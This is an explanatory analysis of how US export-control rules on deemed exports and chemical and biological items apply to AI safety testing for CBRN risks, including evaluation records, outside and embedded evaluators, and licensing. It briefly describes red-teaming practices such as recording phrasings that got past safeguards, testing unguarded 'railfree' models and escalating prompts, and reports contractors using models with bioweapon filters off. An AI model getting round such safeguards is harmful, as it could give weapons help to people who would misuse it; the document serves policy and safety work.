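# Export-control licensing for AI safety testing: deemed exports, CBRN evaluations and general authorisations

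## What CBRN testing of AI models produces, and who sees it

A CBRN evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The large AI developers run these evaluations before they release a new model, usually with help from outside specialists, some of whom are not American. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to address the possibility that showing test material to those specialists might count as exporting it. In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025) proposed that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) grant general authorisations for exports connected with CBRN safety work. These are standing permissions that nobody has to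 apply for. Failing that, he proposed that the agencies confirm that the work needs no authorisation, so that vetted staff could test without a long wait for licences.

The White House office had invited the public to name federal rules that hold back AI. In its Federal Register notice, the office asked for legal citations and said it would not respond to individual submissions. OpenAI's paragraph on CBRN work includes no citation and no example of a test that a licence delayed. The letter therefore shows that a leading developer sees a problem, but not how large the problem is.

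US export controls cover information as well as goods, so they can apply to a safety test even if nothing leaves the building. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses and the "technology", or information, necessary to develop, produce or use them. DDTC runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the "technical data" required to design, develop, produce or operate them. The Energy Department's separate rules, in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require companies to get authorisation before sharing certain nuclear technology with foreign recipients or assisting nuclear work abroad.

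US law treats the release of controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A foreign person is an individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, give the example of an American tester in Washington who sends evaluation results to a British colleague in Palo Alto. If the results contain controlled biological information, the tester has exported it to the United Kingdom. Much public information falls outside the controls, but a company's confidential test results generally do not count as public. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel are lawyers who want the agencies to make room for safety testing. They were offering their own interpretation of the rules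 and asking both agencies for guidance on AI evaluations.

### One evaluation cycle

Practice differs between companies, but a thorough evaluation roughly follows the steps below. Each step produces records that somebody has to store, send and read.

| Step | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Expert-written questions | Prompts, answer keys |
| Long agentic tasks | Task descriptions, logs of the model's actions, the designs and protocols it wrote |
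| Extended conversations | Transcripts, notes on which phrasings got past the safeguards |
| Human studies | Scenarios, a sample plan, participants' plans, more transcripts |
| Grading | Scoring guides, expert ratings |
| Report | A full confidential version and a shorter public one |
| Repair of safeguards | New training examples, changes to filters, results of the retest |

Much of the biology testing uses question sets that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* put them at around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes one such set, BioTIER, which has 542 prompts written by subject experts with doctoral-level training. The prompts fall into three tiers: a narrow band of topics that SecureBio would restrict,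 a band for verified researchers, and ordinary biology that a model ought to answer. Only the hazardous part of such a set is likely to raise export-control concerns, and there the answer key probably matters more than the questions because it records what an expert judged correct.

In an agentic task, the model is given tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Bloomfield and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests, in which the model has to design biological sequences and write matching laboratory protocols. In other exercises, it engineers harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Testers also hold long conversations with the model about weapon design and record how easily a user can get around its safeguards this way. Nobody knows in advance what these exercises will produce, and even an innocuous prompt can lead to an answer that is subject to export controls. This is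 awkward for a licensing system that requires applicants to describe the information first.

Testers who want to know what a model can do, rather than what it will agree to do, need a version that refuses less. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows the usual arrangement, although it covered software tasks, not weapons. OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. In a CBRN evaluation, this kind of access would differ from a transcript, which holds a fixed amount of information, because a person with a login to an unguarded model can keep producing more.

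Studies with human participants produce the most records. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail one of the largest so far, run by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the 2,000 or so who registered, and ended with 527 participants who had little or no training in the relevant science. Each participant received a scenario with an adversary profile and a budget, and wrote an attack plan for it. One group used ordinary internet search, a second had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. This design measures how much the model helps people create a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one.

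The participants' sessions produced 6,829 conversations with the model, containing 27,766 prompts and responses. Facilitators, one for every five to fifteen participants, checked each plan at the end of the session, and a second check followed. Then 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations scored every plan, and one or two more joined when the scores differed widely. At least about six people therefore saw each plan, counting its writer and the facilitator.

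The grading matters for export control because it is evidence of what the records contain. Gupta and colleagues counted help as material only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. The model met that test only in the radiological domain. Yet the experts rated its instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain. A transcript can therefore contain expert-level instruction even when the model falls short of the danger threshold. Such a transcript is not necessarily controlled, since expert instruction may repeat information available in any library, but a reassuring test result is no reason to treat the records as harmless.

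Reports come in more than one version, and the public version can contain much less than the outside evaluator saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example from a different subject, the speed of AI research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. A CBRN report would have a second reason for redaction, the danger of the information itself. An export-control officer has to worry about the full version, which goes to the people who have to act on it.

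Once developers repair a model, they test it again. After the radiological finding, the Amazon team added adversarial examples to the model's training data, updated the content filter and retested until the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Engineers need to see what went wrong to fix it, so the testing team passes the sensitive transcripts to the training team. Such repairs are common. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing also continues after release. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers because it found that the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different days.

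### Who handles the material

Company staff write many of the tests and read most of the results. A small number of specialist contractors are also involved, and Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights among them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines a third-party assessment as an evaluation that confirms or adds to the evidence for a safety claim. For its o3 model, OpenAI used the American and British government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, according to survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). These testers received early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) as well as the candidates for release. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the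 British one is the AI Security Institute. Sending a controlled transcript to the British institute's staff in London is an ordinary export, not a deemed export.

Access to less guarded models can also extend well beyond the testing team. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. These contractors were supplying human feedback for training, not testing for CBRN risks, and we can't tell from the number of chats how many touched on biology. But the incident does show that a company may lose track of who has access to a less guarded model.

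Careful evaluators already limit who sees a model's output, to protect confidentiality. At METR, only the researchers evaluating a given model can generate and see its output, and staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames (METR, 2026). Export rules would also restrict access, but by nationality and immigration status, which are not normally relevant to confidentiality.

In autumn 2026 a new type of outside tester appeared, the embedded evaluator, who works inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, including the freedom to speak directly with employees. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a team from METR and listed the biosecurity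 group SecureBio as another evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people over four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for six weeks on site. The first assessments concern alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are not CBRN testing as such. But the resources on offer include model checkpoints and evaluation data, according to the passage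 of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either could bring an assessor into contact with CBRN material.

Critics complain that OpenAI gives outside assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. The complaint is fair as a matter of oversight, since outsiders learn things in unplanned conversations that nobody thought to mention. But those conversations are also the hardest thing to license. Bloomfield and colleagues think that even an informal talk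 with a foreign national about how a model could help militarise a biological agent may be an ITAR export.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these people are foreign persons. Bloomfield and colleagues say that many of the leading biosecurity experts are nationals of Canada, the United Kingdom and EU countries, and that the small group of evaluators frequently includes foreign nationals, but they give no percentage. The Amazon study included a question about registrants' citizenship but reports no breakdown. A count of foreign-born people would overstate the number, because naturalised citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.

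### Permissions and penalties

A case-by-case licence, which an agency grants on application, permits stated transfers to named recipients. It can cover more than one disclosure, since both BIS and DDTC can issue authorisations that last several years and allow repeated transfers to the same people, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. But the first approval can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish an evaluation within weeks. A contractor who joins halfway through will also not be among the named recipients.

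Under a general authorisation, the agency publishes the conditions in advance and anyone who meets them may go ahead without applying. The usual form is a "licence exception" under the EAR and an "exemption" under the ITAR. The company carries the risk of misjudging whether it qualifies. Some transfers need no authorisation at all, because the rules require no licence for that information and destination. OpenAI's request covered both an authorisation, which would come with conditions, and a confirmation that none is needed, which might come with hardly any. BIS can also tell a single company that specified transfers need a licence by sending it an "is-informed letter", the kind of notice at issue in the June 2026 letters to Anthropic.

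Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation of the EAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same maximum for the ITAR. Civil penalties can apply even to unintentional violations. After the January 2025 inflation adjustment, the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $374,000 under the EAR and about $1.27 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. The agencies can also bar a company from exporting. The Atomic Energy Act separately penalises unauthorised nuclear assistance.

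## Deemed exports: sharing information with a foreign colleague

Most export-control rules apply only to exports, and under US law a conversation can be an export. The Export Control Reform Act's definition, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, covers both sending an item out of the country and disclosing technology or source code relating to that item to a foreign person in the United States. BIS can exempt such disclosures from licensing, but probably only Congress could stop them counting as exports.

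The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the same two-part definition in section 734.13 of the EAR. The deemed-export part covers technology and source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. The ITAR definition, in section 120.50 of the Department of State's *22 CFR Part 120*, covers releasing technical data to a foreign person and performing a "defense service" for one, in the United States or abroad. An overview by Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, gives the example of teaching a foreign national how to design or engineer a military item. A specialist who coaches foreign colleagues could therefore need approval even without giving them a document.

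Suppose an American tester in a New York office shows a controlled answer key to a Canadian colleague who is there on a work visa. Under both the EAR and the ITAR, the tester has exported it to Canada, but may not have needed a licence. Under the EAR, that depends on the information and the destination. Certain biological technology can go without a licence to countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items and includes Canada. The ITAR is much stricter. It has exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exclude controlled information about biological agents. If the answer key contained such information, the tester would have needed DDTC's approval first.

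### Who counts as a foreign person

The deemed-export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) or "protected individuals" under 8 U.S.C. 1324b(a)(3), who include refugees and people granted asylum. Everyone else counts as foreign, including people with work visas or pending asylum claims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention tourists, students, scholars, researchers and technical experts as examples.

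Both agencies borrowed part of their export-control definitions from section 1324b, a law against job discrimination. It lists the people whom an employer may not turn away for lacking citizenship. The list includes refugees and asylees, which is why they fall outside the deemed-export rule. An employer can therefore generally share controlled information with the same people it has to treat like citizens when it hires. One exception is that permanent residents who put off applying for citizenship can lose the job protection but still aren't foreign persons.

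A biologist who was born in China and holds a green card can therefore read controlled test results in a Boston office, and this does not count as an export. It doesn't matter whether she is still a Chinese citizen, because the nationality tests apply only to foreign persons. If a colleague in the United States sent her the results while she was visiting Beijing, that would be an ordinary export, because sending information out of the country is an export even if the recipient is a US person.

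Under the ITAR, foreign persons also include foreign governments, international organisations and companies that are not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. A British testing firm could set up an American subsidiary that counts as a US person, but any British employees would still be foreign persons unless they had green cards or another protected status.

### Two nationality tests

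Once a company knows that a colleague is a foreign person, it has to work out which country the export goes to. Under the EAR, the export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it goes to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where the person holds permanent residency. The results often differ for people who have moved.

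| Foreign person | Destination under the EAR | Destinations under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian who became a Canadian citizen and kept both citizenships | Canada | Canada and Haiti |
| The same person after giving up Haitian citizenship | Canada | Canada and Haiti |
| French citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | Canada and France |
| Iranian citizen who later became a British citizen | United Kingdom | United Kingdom and Iran |

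The EAR column follows a general policy in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, which goes by the status a person obtained most recently. This is fairly easy to apply, although a company needs to know the order in which the person obtained each status as well as which passports they hold.

Under the EAR, disclosing controlled information to an Iranian-born toxicologist with British citizenship counts as an export to the United Kingdom, a close American ally. Under the ITAR, the same disclosure is also an export to Iran, even if the toxicologist left as a small child. DDTC has a general policy of refusing licences for countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran.

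In February 2022 the State Department proposed to stop considering past citizenship and count only the citizenships and permanent residencies that a person holds now. The law firm WSGR, whose alert supplied the Haitian-Canadian example, reported that the department had come to see the older information as unnecessary. The change would have made Canada the only destination in the second row of the table. It would also have helped companies abroad, because anti-discrimination law in Australia, Canada and the European Union can make it risky to ask employees about past citizenships. But the ITAR still contained the words "has held or holds citizenship" on 9 September 2026.

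### When information counts as released

A release happens when inspecting something reveals controlled information to a foreign person, or when people exchange such information orally or in writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways this can happen. The foreign person doesn't have to keep a copy.

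If an American evaluator shares a controlled transcript on screen during a video call and a contractor in Berlin reads it, the evaluator has made an ordinary export to Germany, even though the file never left the company's server. If the contractor is an Indian citizen on a temporary German visa, the company must also consider India, because the information has also gone to a national of a third country.

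Large companies more often find that foreign staff could have opened a controlled file on an internal system, but none of them did. The State Department used to treat that kind of theoretical access as an export. In a rule of September 2016, DDTC confirmed "that theoretical or potential access to technical data is not a release", according to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*. BIS takes a similar view. Under its own 2016 rule, an inspection must actually reveal the technology to count as a release, according to the law firm Wiley's *Get Ready Here They Come*. Leaving a file where foreign staff could open it is therefore not a violation in itself, but the company may still have to show that none of them did, which is hard without access records.

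Under the ITAR, a company needs authorisation before it gives a foreign person a password, decryption key or network access code that could open encrypted technical data. A company that encrypts its evaluation records and then gives a foreign engineer the password may therefore have broken the rules before the engineer reads any of them. The EAR provision is narrower and applies only if the person handing over the password knows that an unauthorised release would result. A company can therefore rely more safely on the 2016 statement on theoretical access if it never gave out the means of access than if it gave everybody a login and trusted them not to use it.

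Under both sets of rules, sending or storing unclassified information is also not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard and doesn't deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The information must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it, so an ordinary cloud service whose operator holds the keys would not qualify.

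The exclusion is useful for backups on foreign servers and for messages between Americans that cross a border on the way. It is much less useful to a company that wants a foreign specialist to read the message. If an American developer sends an encrypted transcript to a British tester in London, the transmission is not an export under the EAR, but when the tester opens it, that release needs whatever authorisation sending it unencrypted would have needed. Under the ITAR, the developer can't rely on the exclusion unless the tester already has authorisation to receive the data.

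### When the foreign partner shares it again

US rules still apply after controlled information reaches another country. If the London tester shows the transcript to a colleague who is a national of a third country, that is a "deemed reexport" to the colleague's country. According to BIS's page *Deemed exports*, a firm in country A that receives American technology and employs someone from country B must obtain any licence that a transfer to country B would require.

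BIS has made several exceptions to this in section 734.20 of the EAR. All of them require that the foreign organisation was itself entitled to receive the information. The organisation can then share it with an employee from a third country if exporting it from the United States to that country would not have required a licence. It can also share it with a regular employee whose nationalities are all from a listed group of friendly countries, provided that the sharing takes place in one of those countries or in the United States.

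For other nationalities, the organisation needs procedures to prevent leaks and must meet one of several conditions. The employee can hold a security clearance from the host government, or the organisation can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. These contacts include regular travel to such a country, business relationships there and a salary from it. The employee signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the organisation keeps its screening records for at least five years.

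The exceptions for nationals of friendly countries and for screened staff apply only to a "permanent and regular employee", which would exclude many CBRN specialists. Contractors can meet that definition only if they work full time and exclusively for the organisation, under its direction, in a long-term arrangement, so a chemist who advises three AI companies for a few weeks each would not qualify.

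The screening route considers how a person lives as well as which passport they hold, but only organisations outside the United States can use it. An American developer that shares the same information in its San Francisco office is making a deemed export, not a deemed reexport, so section 734.20 does not apply.

### The rationale and the 2007 review

The case for the rule is that someone who learns about a technology in the United States can take the knowledge home, so a control that applied only at the border would be easy to avoid. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) accepts this reasoning but concludes that the resulting system no longer served its purpose. The Commerce Secretary had appointed the committee after universities and companies objected to proposals to tighten the rule. Its members had security experience. The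 chairman, Norman Augustine, was a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and another member was a former deputy director of the CIA.

The committee found that the United States was the only participant in the multilateral export-control groups with a licensing system of this kind. Other countries relied mostly on visas, intelligence and the protection of commercial secrets. The committee thought that most scientific knowledge would reach America's enemies even if the American system worked perfectly, because they could get it elsewhere. It also thought that excessive controls would cut American laboratories off from research abroad and encourage companies to move their research out of the country.

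The committee also thought the rules covered too much and were hard to follow. The list of controlled items ran from police handcuffs to mass-market computers. When the government asked industry to propose a shorter list, the combined suggestions came to more than 600 pages. The committee also found a gap in the definition of "use" technology hard to defend. Information met the definition only if it covered all six functions, from operation to refurbishing, so two people working together could learn three each and never trigger the licence requirement.

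According to the report, the government received about 900 deemed-export applications a year and approved about 85% of them. It returned most of the rest without a decision, often because the applicant hadn't needed a licence or had left something out. It rejected 24 applications over the latest five years, only one of them in the final year. Three companies had submitted 54% of the applications processed recently, which suggested to the committee that many other organisations did not know about the rule or had found ways around it. Only one deemed-export violation had ever gone to trial.

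These numbers show that the government seldom refused a deemed export, but they don't measure how much the rule burdened companies. If a company gives a task to someone else because it expects a long wait, the licensing statistics don't record that decision. The numbers also provide little evidence of how many harmful transfers the rule deterred, and they are now almost twenty years old.

The committee especially criticized the nationality test, which it called superficial. An Iranian who had only recently become British would get the same treatment as one who had moved to Britain soon after birth. A foreigner who became a US citizen and then returned home would escape the rule. Most of the export violations the committee knew of, including those unrelated to deemed exports, had involved US citizens, although citizens may have had more opportunities to commit them.

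The committee wanted officials to examine each person more closely by considering country of birth, earlier countries of residence and past conduct. It also wanted lighter treatment for organisations that qualified as "trusted entities". This approach was nearly the opposite of what the State Department proposed in 2022, though both were responding to the weakness of citizenship as evidence of loyalty. The committee's approach could also have made the rule harsher for some people. Burns (2007), an export lawyer, noticed that the committee had left it unclear whether green-card holders should keep their exemption.

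Business groups were also critical. In February 2008, twelve organisations told the Commerce Secretary that the recommendations looked impractical and could damage American technological leadership, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public about two of the main ideas, a shorter list of technologies and a broader test of a person's ties (*Record of Comments*, 2008). When BIS (2016) rewrote its definitions to bring them closer to the ITAR, it kept the most recent citizenship or permanent residency as the test.

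The committee's argument that foreigners can get the knowledge elsewhere is weaker for CBRN evaluations than for consumer electronics. The committee itself wanted strict controls on a few highly sensitive military technologies, and it gave the misuse of laboratory equipment to make toxins as an example of a real danger. Its complaint about nationality applies much better to CBRN evaluations. Part of the worry about CBRN test material is that it might help a terrorist of any nationality, and the deemed-export rule doesn't stop a company from showing the material to an American who means harm. A developer that wants to keep dangerous transcripts from such people has to vet its American staff as well, and export law gives no guidance on how to do that.

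### Why "US citizens only" is risky

A company that finds these rules too complicated might restrict CBRN testing to US citizens. That may be illegal, and Bloomfield and colleagues object that it would also make the evaluations worse. They describe it as one of three bad options, along with delaying a product while waiting for a licence and risking breaking the rules.

Section 1324b bars employers with four or more employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment or dismissal. It protects citizens, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents. It makes an exception for restrictions required by another law, a regulation or a government contract. But export law doesn't require companies to exclude permanent residents, refugees or asylees, because it doesn't class them as foreign persons. The exception therefore doesn't protect an employer that cites the ITAR as its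 reason for turning them away.

The Justice Department enforces section 1324b, and in April 2023 it published guidance for employers that handle controlled information. According to the guidance, neither the EAR nor the ITAR requires or permits employers to limit jobs to US citizens. Employers may ask about a person's status to find out whether they need an export licence, but the department advises them to keep this separate from the work-permission check that every new employee goes through.

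An earlier settlement involved work quite similar to reading test transcripts. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay a civil penalty of $132,000 after the department concluded that it had wrongly excluded non-citizens and dual citizens from a document-review project. The firm had misunderstood what the ITAR required. The penalty was small for an international law firm and far below the maximum for a single ITAR violation. But a company that excluded too many people to avoid the larger fine would still be breaking the law, and it would lose testers it could have used without a licence.

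Restricting a job to US persons is legally safer, provided the work actually involves controlled information. Section 1324b does not protect people on temporary work visas from citizenship discrimination, so an employer can decline to hire them for a job that would require an export licence. But the employer can't reject a permanent resident for having been born in China, because federal law also forbids discrimination by national origin.

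Even the lawful version excludes every foreign specialist without a green card or protected status. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* in which researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom showed how AI could defeat the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and helped to fix the weaknesses. An all-American team might have found the same weaknesses, but it would have had fewer experts to draw on.

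## Chemical and biological test material under US Commerce and State Department rules

A foreign colleague's nationality matters only if the test material contains controlled information. For chemistry and biology, two government lists set out what is controlled. The Commerce Department's list covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, chemicals used to make chemical weapons, and information on how to produce them. The State Department's list covers chemical warfare agents and biological agents modified to make them more effective weapons. A single conversation with an AI model can move from material on the Commerce list to material on the State list, so a British tester might be free to read the first few answers but need government approval to read the rest.

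### How the Commerce list covers information

*The Commerce Control List*, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sorts items into numbered categories and gives each entry a short code. The letter in the code shows the type of item, with C for materials and E for technology, so a pathogen and the know-how for producing it have separate entries. Five entries matter most for CBRN evaluations.

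| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1C350 | Precursors, the ingredients and intermediate chemicals for chemical weapons |
| 1C351 | Named human and animal pathogens and toxins |
| 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing many listed materials, including those above |
| 1E350 | Technology for plants that make the 1C350 chemicals |
| 1E351 | Technology for disposing of the listed chemicals, pathogens and toxins |

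To classify a test document, an export-control officer looks up the material it discusses, finds the technology entry linked to that material, and checks whether the entry covers the information in the document. The basic definition of technology, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* by the Pentagon's technology-security office (DTSA), covers any "necessary" information, from a blueprint to a spoken remark. But the list's General Technology Note limits control to "required" technology, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

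The "peculiarly responsible" test works well for a computer chip, because the list sets a performance threshold and a lawyer can ask which know-how gets a chip past it. But a pathogen entry mostly names an organism, and it's hard to say which part of a growth protocol is peculiarly responsible for an organism being what it is. A step that matters only for the listed organism is probably controlled, while sterile handling and common growth media, which are used for thousands of harmless species, probably aren't. Much ordinary laboratory craft falls between these cases, and many evaluations test it.

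The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines the other limiting words, which also come from engineering. "Development" means every stage before serial production, such as design research and prototypes. "Production" covers the stages from product engineering to quality assurance. Information meets the definition of "use" only if it covers all six functions from operation to refurbishing, a definition that the 2007 advisory committee criticised.

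The definition of "use" matters mainly for laboratory and plant equipment. The chemical and biological controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* extend to "use" technology for that equipment, but for pathogens they cover technology for production or disposal. A transcript that explains how to operate a listed machine, but not how to install or overhaul it, probably isn't "use" technology.

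BIS has removed this loophole from its separate rules on weapons programmes. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021) explains that the "use" part of those rules previously applied only if a weapons project involved all six activities, whereas any one of them is now enough.

The controls on chemical plants give the government broader reach. They cover plant design, the choice of equipment, staff training and "consultation on specific problems". If a tester asks a model to diagnose faults in an imaginary precursor plant, the transcript may closely resemble a consultant's advice, so it could be controlled even though it contains no complete design.

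### Why most allied nationals need no licence

If a document contains controlled technology, whether sharing it requires a licence depends on the destination, which for a deemed export is the colleague's country. Most chemical and biological technology needs a licence for every country except the members of the Australia Group. The group has 42 participating states and the European Union (Brockmann and Héau, 2025, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*). Members agree on common lists and guidelines, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

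A Canadian, British or German specialist in an American office can read most controlled chemical and biological material without a licence from BIS. The main exception is technology for producing or disposing of the toxins covered by two entries, which needs a licence for all destinations, explicitly including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. A question set on toxins might contain hundreds of answers that a Canadian could read without a licence, but someone would have to identify the few that require one.

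The company needs a licence to share nearly all of this technology with colleagues from outside the group, such as South African and Chinese nationals. BIS decides case by case whether a transfer would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons, and refuses if it would. Applications for China also go through a national-security review, and BIS's policy is to refuse applications for Russia and Belarus, with narrow exceptions.

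Companies should check these points in the regulation itself. Base's *ECCN 1E351*, an online copy of the entry on disposal technology, lists anti-terrorism as the only reason for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security also applies its chemical and biological controls to that entry, so a reader relying on the copy could wrongly conclude that only exports to a few hostile countries need a licence.

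The Australia Group rule weakens the case for OpenAI's request under Commerce Department rules. If the leading foreign specialists come mostly from Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU, they can already read most of the Commerce-listed material they need without a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the rule may be enough for a company whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. Under Commerce rules, the remaining problem is with other nationalities and the two toxin entries.

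The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* also includes a catch-all control. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the EAR that it knows someone will use to make chemical or biological weapons, even if the item is unlisted or the destination is an ally. *Don't Forget the Catch-All*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that policy discussions have concentrated on listed items and named end users rather than catch-all controls.

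One of the worst things a model could do in an evaluation is design an agent that isn't on any control list. The Commerce entries for listed agents might not cover information about such an agent, and the catch-all would cover it only if the exporter knew of a weapons use, which an honest evaluator doesn't expect. At least under the Commerce rules, the design could therefore be easier to share than a routine answer about a familiar pathogen.

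### What moves information to the State list

Category XIV of the State Department's Munitions List covers toxicological agents and related equipment. In general, State controls chemical warfare agents and a few of their closest precursors, while Commerce controls ordinary precursors. Commerce also normally controls natural pathogens, but control moves to State if someone has altered the pathogen, genetically or physically, in specified ways that would make it more effective as a weapon.

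Category XIV covers both the agents and technical data directly related to them, but not general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The ITAR definition of technical data also uses the word "required" but doesn't explain it, so a company has less support for arguing that a passage is merely background.

Category XIV also includes defence services, so coaching can need approval. An American expert who explains the errors in a British colleague's written answer may be providing such a service, even if the colleague wrote all of it.

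A single follow-up prompt can change which department is responsible for a model's answer. Suppose a tester asks how laboratories grow a listed bacterium, then asks how someone might alter it for use as a weapon. The first answer falls under Commerce's rules, and a British colleague can probably read it without a licence. The second may be technical data, in which case the company needs authorisation from the State Department's DDTC before the colleague sees it. Testers often escalate in this way on purpose to find the point at which a model refuses.

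The change matters because the ITAR have no equivalent of the Australia Group rule. A company needs authorisation to share material even with a British or Canadian colleague, and the stricter nationality test also applies. For a team from allied countries, which list a transcript falls under may matter more than how dangerous it is.

A company that is unsure which department's rules apply can ask DDTC for a formal decision, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. A manufacturer can get one decision for a product and then sell it for years, but the process suits an evaluator badly because every test produces new text. A cautious company will probably treat anything about weaponisation as State Department material and keep it from foreign staff.

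Some of the expertise comes into the United States from abroad, which is easier. If a British chemist writes an answer key and sends it to San Francisco, the American who reads it has exported nothing under US law. Problems start when information goes back to the foreign expert. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian researcher at an AI company who writes prompts to draw production instructions for a toxin out of a model. The researcher already knew what was in the prompts, but the model's answer may contain something new to them.

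### Classifying the material from one test

The table applies these rules to five things that a single evaluation might produce. Neither BIS nor DDTC had issued guidance on AI outputs when Just Security published *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, so "settled" means that the wording of the rules leaves little room for dispute, not that an agency has ruled on the point.

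| Material | Commerce rules | State rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | Not controlled if it gives no production detail | Not controlled if it stays with general science | Settled |
| Answer key | Controlled if it contains non-public information required to produce a listed item | Controlled if it contains technical data on a Category XIV agent | Principle settled, borderline answers disputed |
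| Transcript with production guidance | Probably controlled if the guidance is sound and not public | Probably controlled if it concerns a Category XIV agent | Disputed |
| Summary score | Not controlled | Not controlled | Settled |
| Safeguard-repair dataset | Depends on the examples in it | Depends on the examples in it | Disputed |

A summary score, such as "the model answered 70% of the questions correctly", is the easiest case because it only describes the model, and nobody could use it to produce a pathogen. The company may still want to keep the score secret, since an attacker could use it to choose which model to try, but that isn't a reason for export control.

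General questions are nearly as easy, except for troubleshooting questions that describe a laboratory procedure in detail and ask what went wrong. Such a question may reveal most of the procedure, so an export-control officer should treat it like an answer key.

The risk from an answer key depends largely on its format. A multiple-choice key may contain one isolated fact per question, and an isolated fact will seldom be what makes production possible. Written explanations are riskier because they include the expert's reasoning as well as the result. Answers can also reveal more together than separately if the questions follow a production process from start to finish. The rules don't make clear whether a company should classify each answer separately or the file as a whole.

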